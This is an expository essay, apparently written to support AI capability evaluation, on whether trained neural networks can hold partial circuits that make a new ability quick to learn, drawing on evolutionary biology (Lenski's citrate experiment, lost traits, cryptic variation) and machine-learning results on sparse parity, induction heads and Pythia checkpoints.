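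Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argue that citrate use took 31,000 generations to appear in Lenski's experiment because of the experimental conditions. They kept bacteria in medium containing citrate, either as the only food or with a little glucose or glycerol that ran out quickly, and transferred them at most once a week. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. Lenski's original strain gained the ability in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks. Bacteria without the *citT* gene never gained it.

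Counting generations makes the difference look bigger than it was, because the bacteria divided about six times a week and spent the remaining days starving. Nine weeks is still much less than the roughly 15 years Lenski's population took.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues suggest that the starving bacteria first acquired extra copies of *citT*, which let in a little citrate, and only later gained a better switch for the gene. Even a little citrate helps a starving cell, so selection favored the extra copies. Lenski's flasks received fresh glucose every day, and slow-growing cells with extra copies would have been diluted away before they could benefit.

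Other papers on Lenski's populations in effect answer the objection, though one was published before it. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that the population had adapted early on to eating acetate, a waste product that other cells release. This changed the cells' metabolism so that access to citrate, previously harmful, became slightly beneficial. Large improvements in growth on glucose were also becoming rarer, so weak citrate users faced less competition and could persist. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* notes that two mutations are enough for strong growth on citrate in reconstructed strains, but that in the experiment this route was apparently unavailable until earlier mutations made it possible.

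The direct-selection experiments show that *E. coli* doesn't need tens of thousands of generations of preparation to use citrate. This is compatible with the replays, in which later clones did better than earlier ones, because how close the bacteria were to the new ability depended partly on the conditions in which they continued to evolve. The same could be true of a trained network, where one fine-tuning method might reward the steps towards a missing part and another might not.

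The direct-selection experiments also compared bacteria missing different numbers of parts. The protein that imports citrate exports another useful compound, succinate, in exchange. To use citrate efficiently, a cell must bring the succinate back in with a second protein, DctA. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) explains that K-12, a common laboratory strain, can already do this, but Lenski's strain cannot because the system that switches DctA on is defective. Under similar conditions, 15 of 16 flasks of K-12 gained the ability to use citrate, compared with 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's strain.

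Those strains also differ in other ways, so a better comparison is between K-12 with and without the gene for DctA. With citrate as the only food, normal K-12 produced citrate users within 40 days. K-12 without the gene produced one after 134 days, and none in 63 days in the weekly-transfer experiments. Neither version can grow on citrate in oxygen at first, so both would have scored the same on an initial test. The numbers are small, but they support the idea that one extra missing part can cause a long delay that the initial test does not predict.

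### How long unused genes last

Unused genes gradually decay, like the spare gene copies in the previous section. In the 1890s the palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed that organisms never return exactly to an earlier state. Biologists now often take this idea, known as Dollo's law, to mean that a complex trait cannot reappear once lost. *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy* (2026) describes the law more cautiously as a generalisation about probabilities.

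In 1994, Marshall, Raff and Raff tried to estimate how long a silent gene remains recoverable. *Molecular Tooth Decay* (DeSalle, 2009) gives their estimate as 0.5 to 6 million years for genes up to about 2,000 DNA letters long. The estimate has a wide margin of error. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* (Jackman, Lynch and Gibert, 2025) cites a later estimate by Collin and Miglietta of about 8 million years, with an outer limit of 16 to 24 million.

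Tooth enamel is a good test because one of the genes needed to make it, *ENAM*, seems to have no other important function. Mice without a working copy lack true enamel but are otherwise normal. In *Molecular Decay of the Tooth Gene Enamelin (ENAM)*, Meredith, Gatesy and colleagues (2009) examined the gene in 20 mammal species that have no teeth or have teeth without enamel, including anteaters, armadillos and baleen whales. In 17 of them, inserted or deleted DNA letters had disrupted the instructions for the protein. All 20 had at least one premature stop signal in the gene.

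The researchers also compared the rate of mutations that alter the protein with the rate of mutations that don't. They would expect a ratio of 1 if selection had stopped protecting the gene. The ratio was 0.51 in lineages with enamel and 1.02 in those where the gene was already broken. None of the lineages with a broken gene had regained enamel. DeSalle reports a calculated 1.4% chance that *ENAM* could recover its function after 10 million years.

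Unused genes decay at very different speeds. In baleen whales, *ENAM* appears to have changed at roughly a seventh of the average mammalian rate. Meredith and colleagues found no single disabling mutation shared by all the baleen whales they studied, although fossils suggest that their common ancestor was already toothless.

None of these figures limits how long a dormant part of a neural network can last. Genes decay because copying errors accumulate as organisms reproduce, whereas a network's weights change only during training. A saved checkpoint is more like one of Lenski's frozen samples, which kept whatever preparatory mutations it had when it was frozen. A dormant part may decay if training continues without using it.

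### Lost traits that seem to return

Genes for a lost trait last much longer if they have another use. Humans and some other primates cannot make vitamin C because the gene for the last enzyme in the process is broken. According to Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, the genes for the earlier steps remain intact because the body needs them for other purposes, so the mechanism is missing only one part.

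Short DNA switches can also outlast whole genes, because a shorter sequence collects fewer damaging mutations. Forni and colleagues cite simulations in which switches shorter than 100 letters remain recoverable for tens of millions of years. Jackman and colleagues describe an example in zebrafish, whose ancestors lost their mouth teeth at least 50 million years ago but kept their throat teeth. A zebrafish switch for a tooth-related gene still works in the mouth of a related fish that has teeth there. When the researchers used a drug to stop zebrafish embryos from breaking down a signalling chemical, the embryos began to grow teeth in their mouths.

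Birds have kept only part of the mechanism for making teeth. A mutation that kills chicken embryos before they hatch also causes them to form partial teeth, but these have no enamel, and birds' genes for making enamel have decayed.

Jackman and colleagues propose that a lost structure can return only if the animal still has a related structure elsewhere in its body. One frog species appears to have regained teeth in its lower jaw more than 200 million years after its ancestors lost them, but frogs kept teeth in their upper jaws throughout. Some Eurasian lynxes have a molar that other living cats lack, and they also have other teeth. The wings of stick insects are harder to explain this way, because many stick insects have no wings at all. Forni and colleagues suggest that plates on the insect's back use many of the same genes and could have preserved them. If so, the related structure that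 remains may be very hard to recognise.

Most claims that a lost trait has returned rely on family trees. If a winged species sits among wingless ones, researchers may infer that its ancestors lost their wings and that it regained them. That inference can be wrong if the tree is wrong, or if species with the trait die out at a different rate from species without it. Forni and colleagues think that some cases, including stick-insect wings and the return of tadpoles in certain frogs, are still supported by newer methods of analysis, but that others remain doubtful.

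Some traits that seem to have returned were never lost. One species of parasitoid wasp, a group whose young feed on other insects, was thought unable to make fat, but it does so when its host is lean and stops when its host is fatty. Its mechanism for making fat was intact but switched off under some conditions. Biologists had thought that parasitoid wasps lost this ability more than 200 million years ago and that several species later regained it. Other traits returned through genes acquired from other species. Some yeasts regained the ability to digest the sugar galactose this way, tens of millions of years after their own genes for it had disappeared. A family tree showing only which species can digest galactose would look the same if the yeasts had instead reactivated dormant genes.

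## Theory: how parts already in place shorten a search

The bacteria without FleQ swam again within days because a single mutation was enough to help them. The search is much harder when an ability needs several changes and none of them helps on its own. Evolutionary biologists and learning theorists have separately found conditions in which starting with some of the parts makes this search much shorter.

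### Crossing a fitness valley

Suppose an animal would be better off with four particular mutations but slightly worse off with any one, two or three of them. Biologists call this a fitness valley, because the population has to pass through less fit forms to reach the fitter one. Selection keeps each mutation rare, so all four rarely occur together in one animal. Sexual reproduction can combine mutations from different parents, but it also separates them, because an animal with all four will almost certainly mate with one that doesn't have them all, and most of its offspring will lack some.

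Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation*, modelled how hidden variation could get a population across such a valley. In their model, the mutations do little harm at first because their effects are mostly hidden. When the environment changes, each mutation becomes more harmful on its own, but the full set becomes beneficial. They simulated what happened next at least 100,000 times for each set of conditions and counted how often the full set took over the population.

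In this model, selection against hidden mutations has been weak, so they are already more common than new mutations when the environment changes. Once mutations are common enough, mating assembles the full set more often than it breaks it up.

There are also many possible sets of mutations. A population with 220 hidden mutations has 24,090 possible pairs and about 95 million possible sets of four. Using rough figures for fruit flies, Trotter and colleagues estimate that about 100 million sets of four would be available. Any one set is unlikely to take over, and larger sets are less likely to do so than smaller ones, but the number of possible sets more than offsets these low odds. When mutations are well hidden and arise often enough, more than half of the successful adaptations in the model involve at least two mutations.

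This conclusion depends on how likely a set of mutations is to be useful. Trotter and colleagues assume that this probability does not fall steeply as sets get larger, and they acknowledge that a fall of many orders of magnitude with each added mutation could overturn their result. The argument from numbers also concerns the chance of gaining some new adaptation, no matter which. A safety test is usually for one particular ability, and only the head start is relevant to that.

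Hidden variation doesn't always help. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) used a population-genetic model to show that tolerance of mutations can either slow adaptation or speed it up. In their model, hidden variation can speed adaptation as long as no individual can reach every possible trait by a single mutation, because individuals with different hidden mutations can then reach different traits.

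The kind of spare part also affects how many new traits a system can reach. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2009) describes simulations in which systems built from exact duplicates tolerated mutations well but could reach few new traits. Systems with the same total of functions, but whose components overlapped only partly in function, also tolerated mutations and could reach many new traits.

### How selection improves the hidden stock

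Many hidden mutations could do more harm than good if most of them were destructive. Masel (2013), in *Q&A*, argues that selection removes the worst ones because mutations are rarely hidden completely. Her main example is a yeast protein that helps the cell stop reading a gene at the right place. The protein sometimes clumps into a prion, which leaves less of it working, so the cell reads past the ends of genes more often. The DNA beyond the end of a gene normally has almost no effect, so mutations accumulate there.

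According to Griswold and Masel (2009), in *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI+]*, a cell with the prion reads past the end of a gene about 1% of the time, and a cell without it does so about 0.3% of the time. Suppose a mutation past the end of the gene lowers fitness in proportion to how often the cell reads it. A mutation that would be fatal if always read then lowers the fitness of a cell without the prion by about 0.3%. In an effective population of five million, selection can act on reductions above roughly one part in five million, so this mutation soon disappears. A mutation that would lower fitness by 0.001% if always read lowers it by only three parts in 100 million in a cell without the prion, which is too little for selection to act on. The mutations that remain are therefore mostly mild.

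Griswold and Masel also used simulations to test whether selection would favour the ability to form the prion. Selection favoured it only if yeast occasionally needed adaptations involving two genes at once. When one gene was enough, ordinary mutation worked just as well. This agrees with the valley model, in which hidden variation is most useful for changes that have to occur together.

Even after this filtering, most of what emerges is unhelpful. According to *Prion Switching in Response to Environmental Stress* (Tyedmers, Madariaga and Lindquist, 2008), the traits revealed by the prion are advantageous in roughly 25% of cases.

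None of this requires a special mechanism for storing variation. In Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner's 2004 theory, almost any large genetic or environmental change releases hidden variation if the effects of genes depend on other genes or on the environment, as they commonly do.

An experiment on a yeast gene involved in packaging DNA supports this view. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis* reports that the gene alters the effects of many mutations but does not make yeast more robust to new mutations overall. Masel explains that deleting such a gene can expose the effects of some mutations and hide those of others.

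Simulated networks of genes behave similarly. *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* (Ng and Kinjo, 2022) reviews models in which each gene's activity depends on a weighted sum of the other genes' activities, which makes the models mathematically equivalent to a type of artificial neural network. In one such model, populations that tolerated mutations well had more varied genes and produced more varied traits after a large disturbance. If the same applies to trained networks, a new ability that appears after researchers disturb a network is not evidence that training had added something to block it.

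### Searching without partial credit

Learning theorists study a problem closely related to the fitness valley, called sparse parity. It is the general form of the earlier three-digit parity task. The answer is the parity of *k* of *n* random bits, where *k* is much smaller than *n*, and the learner has to find out which *k* bits matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the parity of any other set of bits has no correlation with the correct answer, so a wrong guess gives no clue about which of its bits are right.

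Suppose that 5 bits out of 20 matter. A learner that knows some of them has fewer possibilities left to check.

| Relevant bits already known | Possible choices for the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,504 |
| 1 | 3,876 |
| 2 | 816 |
| 3 | 136 |
| 4 | 16 |

Knowing three of the bits shortens the search by a factor of 114. But this task's scores cannot show whether those three are correct, so the knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier task that rewarded it.

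For a fixed *k*, the number of possible choices grows roughly as *n*^*k*. A learner that relies on noisy averages over the data provably needs at least on the order of *n*^*k* queries, and gradient training is approximately a learner of this kind. About *k* log *n* examples contain enough information to identify the bits, so the difficulty is in computation rather than a shortage of data. If the examples contain no errors, a computer can find the bits quickly by solving linear equations, but gradient training does not use this method.

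### Staircases and leaps

The search becomes much easier if the data also reward partial solutions. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of several bits is simply their product. They compare two functions that a network might have to learn from *d* input bits:

- *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄
- *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄

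The single product and the longer function, called a staircase, depend on the same four bits, but the staircase is much easier to learn. The bit *z*₁ correlates with the answer by itself, so the network finds it early. Once it has found *z*₁, the term *z*₁*z*₂ makes *z*₂ easier to find, and so on. With *d* input bits, learning the staircase takes on the order of *d* training steps, while the single product takes on the order of *d*³. For 100 input bits, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 steps versus a million.

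Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty with a number called the leap. It is the largest number of new bits that any term of a function adds to the earlier terms, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. For a leap *L* of 2 or more, they expect learning to take about *d*^(*L* − 1) steps.

A single intermediate reward can therefore greatly shorten the search. A product of eight bits has a leap of 8, but if the function also includes the product of the first four, the leap falls to 4. With 100 input bits, this reduces the expected number of steps from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁶.

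The general rule is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for a particular class of functions, with normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) establishes a staircase-type condition that is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn in about *d* steps. The rule assumes that the network sees each example only once, and Dong points out that reusing examples can get around the rule.

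These results suggest how ordinary training could produce partial circuits. A large body of text may reward different parts of a computation in different places, and later training on the whole computation would then face a smaller leap. This is an inference, because the theorems concern one training run with one fixed goal. The results also suggest that having some of the parts saves little time if the later data reward every step, because a network that starts with none will learn quickly too. Dong estimates by several methods that each additional missing part multiplies the waiting time by about 1.3 to 2.7 in public language models, compared with about 6 or more in artificial tasks. This difference suggests that real circuits form partly through rewarded steps.

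### Progress that the score does not show

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on sparse parity with up to 30 input bits, of which up to four mattered. In most cases the networks performed at chance for a long time and then improved abruptly. If they had been guessing blindly until they found the answer, some would have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. The time a network took also depended mainly on its random starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

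Training makes steady progress even while accuracy is flat. An untrained network already gives every input bit some small influence, so all the parts are present at very low strength. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, differs slightly between the relevant bits and the others, so training gradually strengthens the relevant ones. Accuracy hardly changes until they are strong enough, but researchers could see the progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

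They also analysed a simplified network that shows how existing parts speed up the learning of the rest. Its inputs fall into *k* groups with one relevant bit in each. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. On average, training pushes the relevant weight in one group with a strength equal to the product of the relevant weights in all the others.

With five groups, the push on each relevant weight is the product of the other four. If all five weights start at 0.1, the initial push on each is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, and they take about 333 units of time to reach 1. If three of the weights are already 1, the initial push on each of the other two is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.1, which is a thousand times stronger, and they reach 1 in about 2 units.

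This qualifies the claim that incomplete circuits get no training signal. A part gets none if another part is completely absent, because the product is then zero. If the other parts are merely weak, it gets a small signal that grows as they strengthen. The score still barely improves, since a network of this type spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49%.

### What random networks already contain

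A serious objection to the whole idea is that networks with random weights already contain working circuits. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a large image-recognition network with random, untrained weights. By choosing which connections to keep, the researchers found a smaller network inside it that performed as well as a trained ResNet-34, a standard network, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs.

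In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found similar results for language. Subnetworks of a random network reached 98% and 92% of the performance of trained networks on two translation tasks, although they also used a pretrained layer to represent the words. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that removing neurons from a large enough two-layer network can produce an approximation of any two-layer network with the same first-layer weights and limited second-layer weights.

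A random network can contain a complete circuit for recognising dogs, but finding that circuit is the hard part. Choosing which connections to keep is a form of learning, even if the weights never change. It can therefore still be informative to say that a trained network contains part of a circuit for some dangerous skill.

*No Free Prune* (2024) measures the effective size of a pruned network by adding the number of remaining weights to the amount of information that the choice of connections contains about the data. It argues that a small network can fit noisy data reliably only if this choice depends heavily on the data. This would explain why researchers have mostly failed to find good subnetworks without first training the full network.

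In the parity example, choosing one set out of 15,504 takes about 14 bits of information, and choosing one pair out of 136 takes about 7. A learner that already has three parts therefore needs about half as much information to finish. A random network contains every possible choice, but nothing in it marks the right one, so it doesn't shorten the search. A component should therefore count as part of a dormant circuit only if it makes the remaining parts easier to find than in a comparable network without it.

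Useful parts helped in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where the pretrained word layer raised their subnetworks' translation scores from 29.45 to 34.14 on one task and from 17.29 to 25.24 on the other.

However, the number of bits a model must learn does not determine how long training will take. In this example, sparse parity needs only 14 bits, but a learner may have to check thousands of sets to get them. Donoway and colleagues' proposed measure, which counts the information a model absorbs during fine-tuning, could therefore make a network look close to an ability that would still take a lot of training.

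### Where evolution and training differ

The valley model relies on a population in which different individuals carry different hidden mutations, but a trained network has a single set of weights. Rajon and Masel (2012), in *Compensatory evolution and the origins of innovations*, suggest that this difference matters less than it seems. They simulated populations over 50 million generations, with ten hidden DNA sequences affecting the same traits. Most of the new traits that a population could reach by switching on one of these sequences would have been available even if every individual had been genetically identical. Mutations in one sequence had offset mutations in others, so the sequences could have large and varied effects that cancelled out while hidden. A network also has many components that affect the same output, so a single network might hold varied hidden effects too.

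Having many copies helps evolution more than it helps training. A larger population produces more mutations, so it is more likely to contain a rare combination of them. But no run in Barak's experiments finished unusually early, so the speedup from training many identical networks in parallel would be much less than proportional to their number.

Ordinary training has no counterpart to recombination. A sexual population needs recombination to bring together mutations from different individuals, but it also breaks up good combinations. A network's parts are already in the same model, and nothing reshuffles them. The frequency threshold in the valley model therefore has no direct equivalent in training, and a network can have a head start only by having more of the parts or stronger ones.

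Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection acts on the results. A gradient gives the direction of improvement for every weight at once, so training can strengthen several weak parts together without waiting for chance to combine them. This helps less when an intermediate step makes performance worse, because the gradient then points back toward the network's earlier weights. A large population can keep a few slightly disadvantaged individuals until one of them acquires the final mutation.

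Time also affects hidden genetic sequences and unused parts of a network differently. In Rajon and Masel's simulations, the effects of well-hidden sequences became more varied as mutations accumulated. Network training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If nothing in the data strengthens a part, weight decay gradually removes it. At 0.001% per step, the part loses half its strength in about 69,000 steps.

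### Four predictions for trained networks

A network that already has some parts of a circuit should learn the ability that the circuit supports in fewer training steps than a matched network from which researchers have removed those parts. The saving should be largest when training on the new data does not reward partial solutions, because a network without the parts then has no easy way to learn them.

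Impairing Hsp90 reveals traits without targeting any of them, and random changes to a network's weights might likewise reveal abilities. This should happen much more often with suppressed abilities than with partial circuits, because many kinds of damage could disable whatever blocks a complete circuit, while a missing part requires a particular addition. In the parity example, a random choice of two bits would have a 1 in 136 chance of completing a set of three. An ability that appears after a random disturbance is therefore weak evidence that the network had a partial circuit.

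Unused parts should decay if training continues. They should decay faster with stronger weight decay or when new tasks use the same components, and more slowly if they also serve another function. A partial circuit would then be most dangerous soon after the training that produced it, or whenever somebody returned to a checkpoint saved at that time.

Most disturbances should do harm. Even in yeast, where selection has already removed the worst hidden mutations, about three-quarters of what the prion reveals is not advantageous. Random changes to a trained network should likewise lower its performance on most tasks much more often than they raise it. If random changes often improved performance on a task, the network probably already had most or all of the circuit, and many different changes could bring it into use.

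## Training runs: abilities that appear abruptly

If a network that has most of a circuit needs little further training to complete it, some models should show no improvement for a long time, then gain one more part and suddenly perform well. Researchers can look for such models in the checkpoints that some developers publish from throughout a training run. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of public language models with 154 checkpoints each. The best-studied ability is continuing a repeated sequence, which depends on the induction circuit.

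### The induction circuit

In this circuit, a previous-token head records which token came before each position, and an induction head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 language models through training and found that induction heads formed early, over a short period. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Models with only one layer did not go through this change, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

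The following year, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* showed that a sudden gain can follow a slow build-up inside a network. It examined small networks learning clock-style addition, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. These networks first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new questions correctly, a delay known as grokking. The researchers found that the finished network adds by treating numbers as rotations around a circle, then measured how much of this circuit was present at earlier checkpoints. The circuit had been growing while the network still failed on new questions. However, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism, which makes them hard to use for an ability that no model has yet gained.

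The two heads also depend on supporting components. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) studied a 127-million-parameter model trained on 100 million words of English. Its previous-token heads worked only because the first layer wrote the same constant signal at every position, which let them attend to the previous position whatever the text contained.

Fittschen and colleagues then copied groups of components from this model into networks with otherwise random weights. They trained each network on 30 million words and compared how well the networks predicted new text. On the scale below, a network that started fully random scores 0%, and one that started with the whole body of the original model scores 100%.

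| Components copied | Share of the original model's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer, previous-token heads and induction heads | 79% |

The first half of the circuit, the previous-token heads, therefore helped a lot on its own. Induction heads without input from previous-token heads helped about as much as random heads did. Some of the 64% may come from other uses of previous-token heads, since information about the preceding word helps a model predict text in many ways.

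The advantage was also temporary. The random networks formed their own induction circuits after about 15 to 30 million words. The original model's lead in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, shrank from 45% after 10 million words to about 1% after 300 million. When a network would learn an ability from ordinary text anyway, a partial circuit mainly helps it learn that ability sooner.

### Supplying the missing attention patterns

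In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The versions differed in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. In one test, the models had to finish a string of characters that had already appeared once. At the two largest sizes, all ten versions succeeded by the end of training, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models gained the ability earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size.

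The researchers then took the last checkpoint before an ability appeared and tried to supply what it lacked:

1. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that answered it correctly and saved each head's attention pattern, which determines how much each position draws on each earlier one.
2. They ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the later version, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for every head.
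3. They replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects, all at once.

With the new patterns, the earlier checkpoint performed nearly as well as the later one. The method also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and identifying an indirect object, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In the string task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to attend to the token to copy, and the model needed both.

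This experiment comes closer than any other on language models to testing a circuit that lacks one part. The replacement changes only which positions the heads attend to. The components that copy information from those positions and process it in later layers still come from the checkpoint that failed, so they must already have been good enough.

But the missing "part" was a set of up to 16 patterns that the later model had computed for the same prompt, so they already contained some of the answer. For example, a pattern that points at "Mary" already reflects the choice between Mary and John. Most Pythia checkpoints are also only 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show how long the other components had been ready.

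Training experiments in the same paper avoid giving away the answer. Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on a parity task with 16 input digits, where each output depended on a fixed subset of the digits. With a subset of eight, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the right digits. In a task with rows of 512 cells, where each cell's next value depends on its neighbours, the same kind of help shortened the initial plateau from more than 10,000 steps to about 100. The network still had to learn what to do with the digits or cells, which was comparatively easy. This strongly supports the premise that completing a circuit can take far less training than building it, at least when the missing part is easy to learn and the hard part is already in place.

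### How much each missing part costs

Dong's parity networks took about the same time to acquire three missing parts regardless of the circuit's total size. Median times for four-part and five-part circuits were 1.37 and 1.19 times those for three-part ones. The 95% intervals for these medians all include everything from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so a moderate effect of total size could have gone unnoticed. When networks started with no parts, the time rose about 13-fold between two-part and five-part circuits.

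Dong found that removing one necessary head leaves a median of 17% of an ability, in tests run fairly soon after the abilities had appeared. The timing matters because by the end of training, the 410-million and one-billion-parameter models had developed interchangeable copies of the parts, and they copied with 95% accuracy whichever head Dong disabled. Disabling heads one at a time in a finished model can therefore make a circuit seem to have no necessary parts.

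In Dong's description, each missing part lengthens the waiting time by a factor of *e*^β, so having four fewer missing parts shortens it by a factor of *e*^(4β).

| Source of the estimate | β | Effect of one part | Effect of four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial addition task | 1.75 | 5.8-fold | About 1,100-fold |
| Artificial parity task | At least 2.40 | At least 11-fold | At least 14,600-fold |
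| Language models, from the timing of an early part | 0.23 | 1.3-fold | About 2.5-fold |
| Language models, from circuits regenerating | 0.47–0.62 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | About 7- to 12-fold |
| Language models, from direct control of the number of parts | About 1.0 | 2.7-fold | About 55-fold |

The difference between the artificial tasks and the language models matters a lot for safety testing. Suppose a model that already has four of the parts needs 1,000 training steps to gain an ability. A model without them needs about 2,500 steps at 0.23 per part, or about 1.1 million at 1.75. The hidden parts barely change how soon the ability could appear in the first case, but in the second they could reduce an impractical amount of fine-tuning to an afternoon's work. The language-model estimates are more relevant, but they come from only two model families, Pythia and OLMo, with at most 1.4 billion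 parameters. Dong's direct measurements also cover circuits of only two to four parts, so applying the estimates to four extra parts is an extrapolation.

Dong no longer treats 1.75 as a clean measure of each part's effect on training time, because the networks found a shortcut. The task was to add up a fixed quantity of preceding numbers. In the sequence 2, 5, 1, 8, 14, for example, each of the last two numbers is the sum of the three before it. The 14 is 5 + 1 + 8, but it is also twice the previous number, 8, minus the first number, 2. The shortcut needs only these two earlier numbers, however many the task says to add. The networks learned the intended method when it had two parts, but learned the shortcut when it had three or more. The median training time was 1,738 steps for three parts and only 962 for six, when the intended method should have taken about 300,000.

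This makes it harder to judge how far a model is from an ability by counting missing parts. The count applies to one known circuit, and training may produce a different one with fewer parts. The bacteria that used NtrC to swim again likewise recovered without replacing the part they had lost.

### Dating an ability before it appears

Dong's 0.23 comes from a consistent timing ratio. In five Pythia models, the full induction circuit appeared about 1.24 times as far into training as the previous-token head. If the head appeared at step 1,000, the circuit should appear at about step 1,240. Dong used this ratio to make predictions for six other models, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was almost identical in OLMo-1B, which has a different design and different training data. Predictions based on random heads had an error of about 42%, too large to be useful.

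A simpler version uses a single attention measurement at step 512, after 0.36% of training, and has a median error of about 13%. The models show no sign of the ability at that point, so the measurement gives advance warning, but only a short time ahead. It also requires knowing which head to watch. Dong took the previous-token head from earlier research.

Dong presents these results as a counterexample to the claim that abilities appear at random times. But both findings could be true, because the seed could determine when the first head appears and the ratio could still predict the rest. Applying the ratio to the ten-seed models would be a better test, since Dong's six test models differed in size or training data rather than in seed alone.

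The choice of task may also explain some of the disagreement. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads appeared soon after about two billion training tokens in most Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues averaged over many examples of each task, while Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts, partly because the same model can start to succeed on different examples at different times.

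### When training can no longer complete the circuit

A network can form an early part of a circuit and then lose the ability to form the next part. Dong's 70-million-parameter model could no longer form an induction circuit after 3,600 steps of plain text. Its error on ordinary text fell smoothly throughout this period, so a developer watching the usual training curves would have seen nothing wrong. Dong puts the cutoff at about 3,200 steps for this model, more than 6,000 for a 160-million-parameter model and more than 8,000 for a 410-million-parameter model.

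Dong reset different groups of weights to random values to find out what the model had lost. Each attention head has query and key weights, which determine the tokens it attends to, and value and output weights, which determine the information it passes on.

| Weights reset before training on repeated passages | Runs in which the circuit formed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key weights | 6 of 6 |
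| Value and output weights | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

The model's heads had settled into fixed attention patterns, and resetting their query and key weights made the heads available again. This agrees with Baherwani and colleagues' conclusion, reached by a different method, that learning where to attend is the difficult step.

Raising the share of repeated passages in the training data could also revive the ability. This worked in every run at 72% or more and in none between 60% and 69%, although Dong ran only two or three models at each level. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn something, because a different data mix or a partial reset might succeed. But resetting these weights also erases the attention patterns that other abilities use, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to keep the rest of the model working.

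Completed circuits can be lost too, though a small amount of relevant training data protects them. In an artificial task, Dong let a circuit form while 25% of the training data used it, then reduced that share while the network continued to train on competing tasks. All eight circuits survived at 2%, five survived at 0.5% and two at 0.1%. With no relevant data, every circuit was lost, and performance fell to chance within 200 steps. Pretraining text is varied enough that it could easily provide this much relevant data for many partial circuits, but narrow fine-tuning might not.

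### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* describes sudden gains with a different cause. The researchers trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Some of the five runs succeeded with plain prompts after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. All five succeeded from about step 6,000 when the researchers adjusted the models' internal signals or exaggerated the prompts.

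They also tested what changed between these two points. In earlier checkpoints, they replaced the component that translates the prompt into internal signals with the version from the end of a successful run. Plain prompts then also began to work at about step 6,000. The network's ability to draw small blue circles was complete by then, and later training mostly connected the prompt to it.

Whether this counts as a suppressed capability or a partial circuit depends on whether the circuit includes reading the prompt. It matters more to someone testing the model that a stronger prompt was enough to reveal the ability, because a thorough test could have found it without any training. In the Pythia models, by contrast, no prompt would supply the missing attention patterns.

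The delay can be very long. In a test with photographs of faces, a model trained for two million steps never learned to produce women in hats from plain prompts, but it could when the researchers adjusted its internal signals. However, most of the evidence comes from simple coloured shapes, and requests to a language model rarely break down into such clearly separate concepts.

### Whether abruptness comes from the scoring

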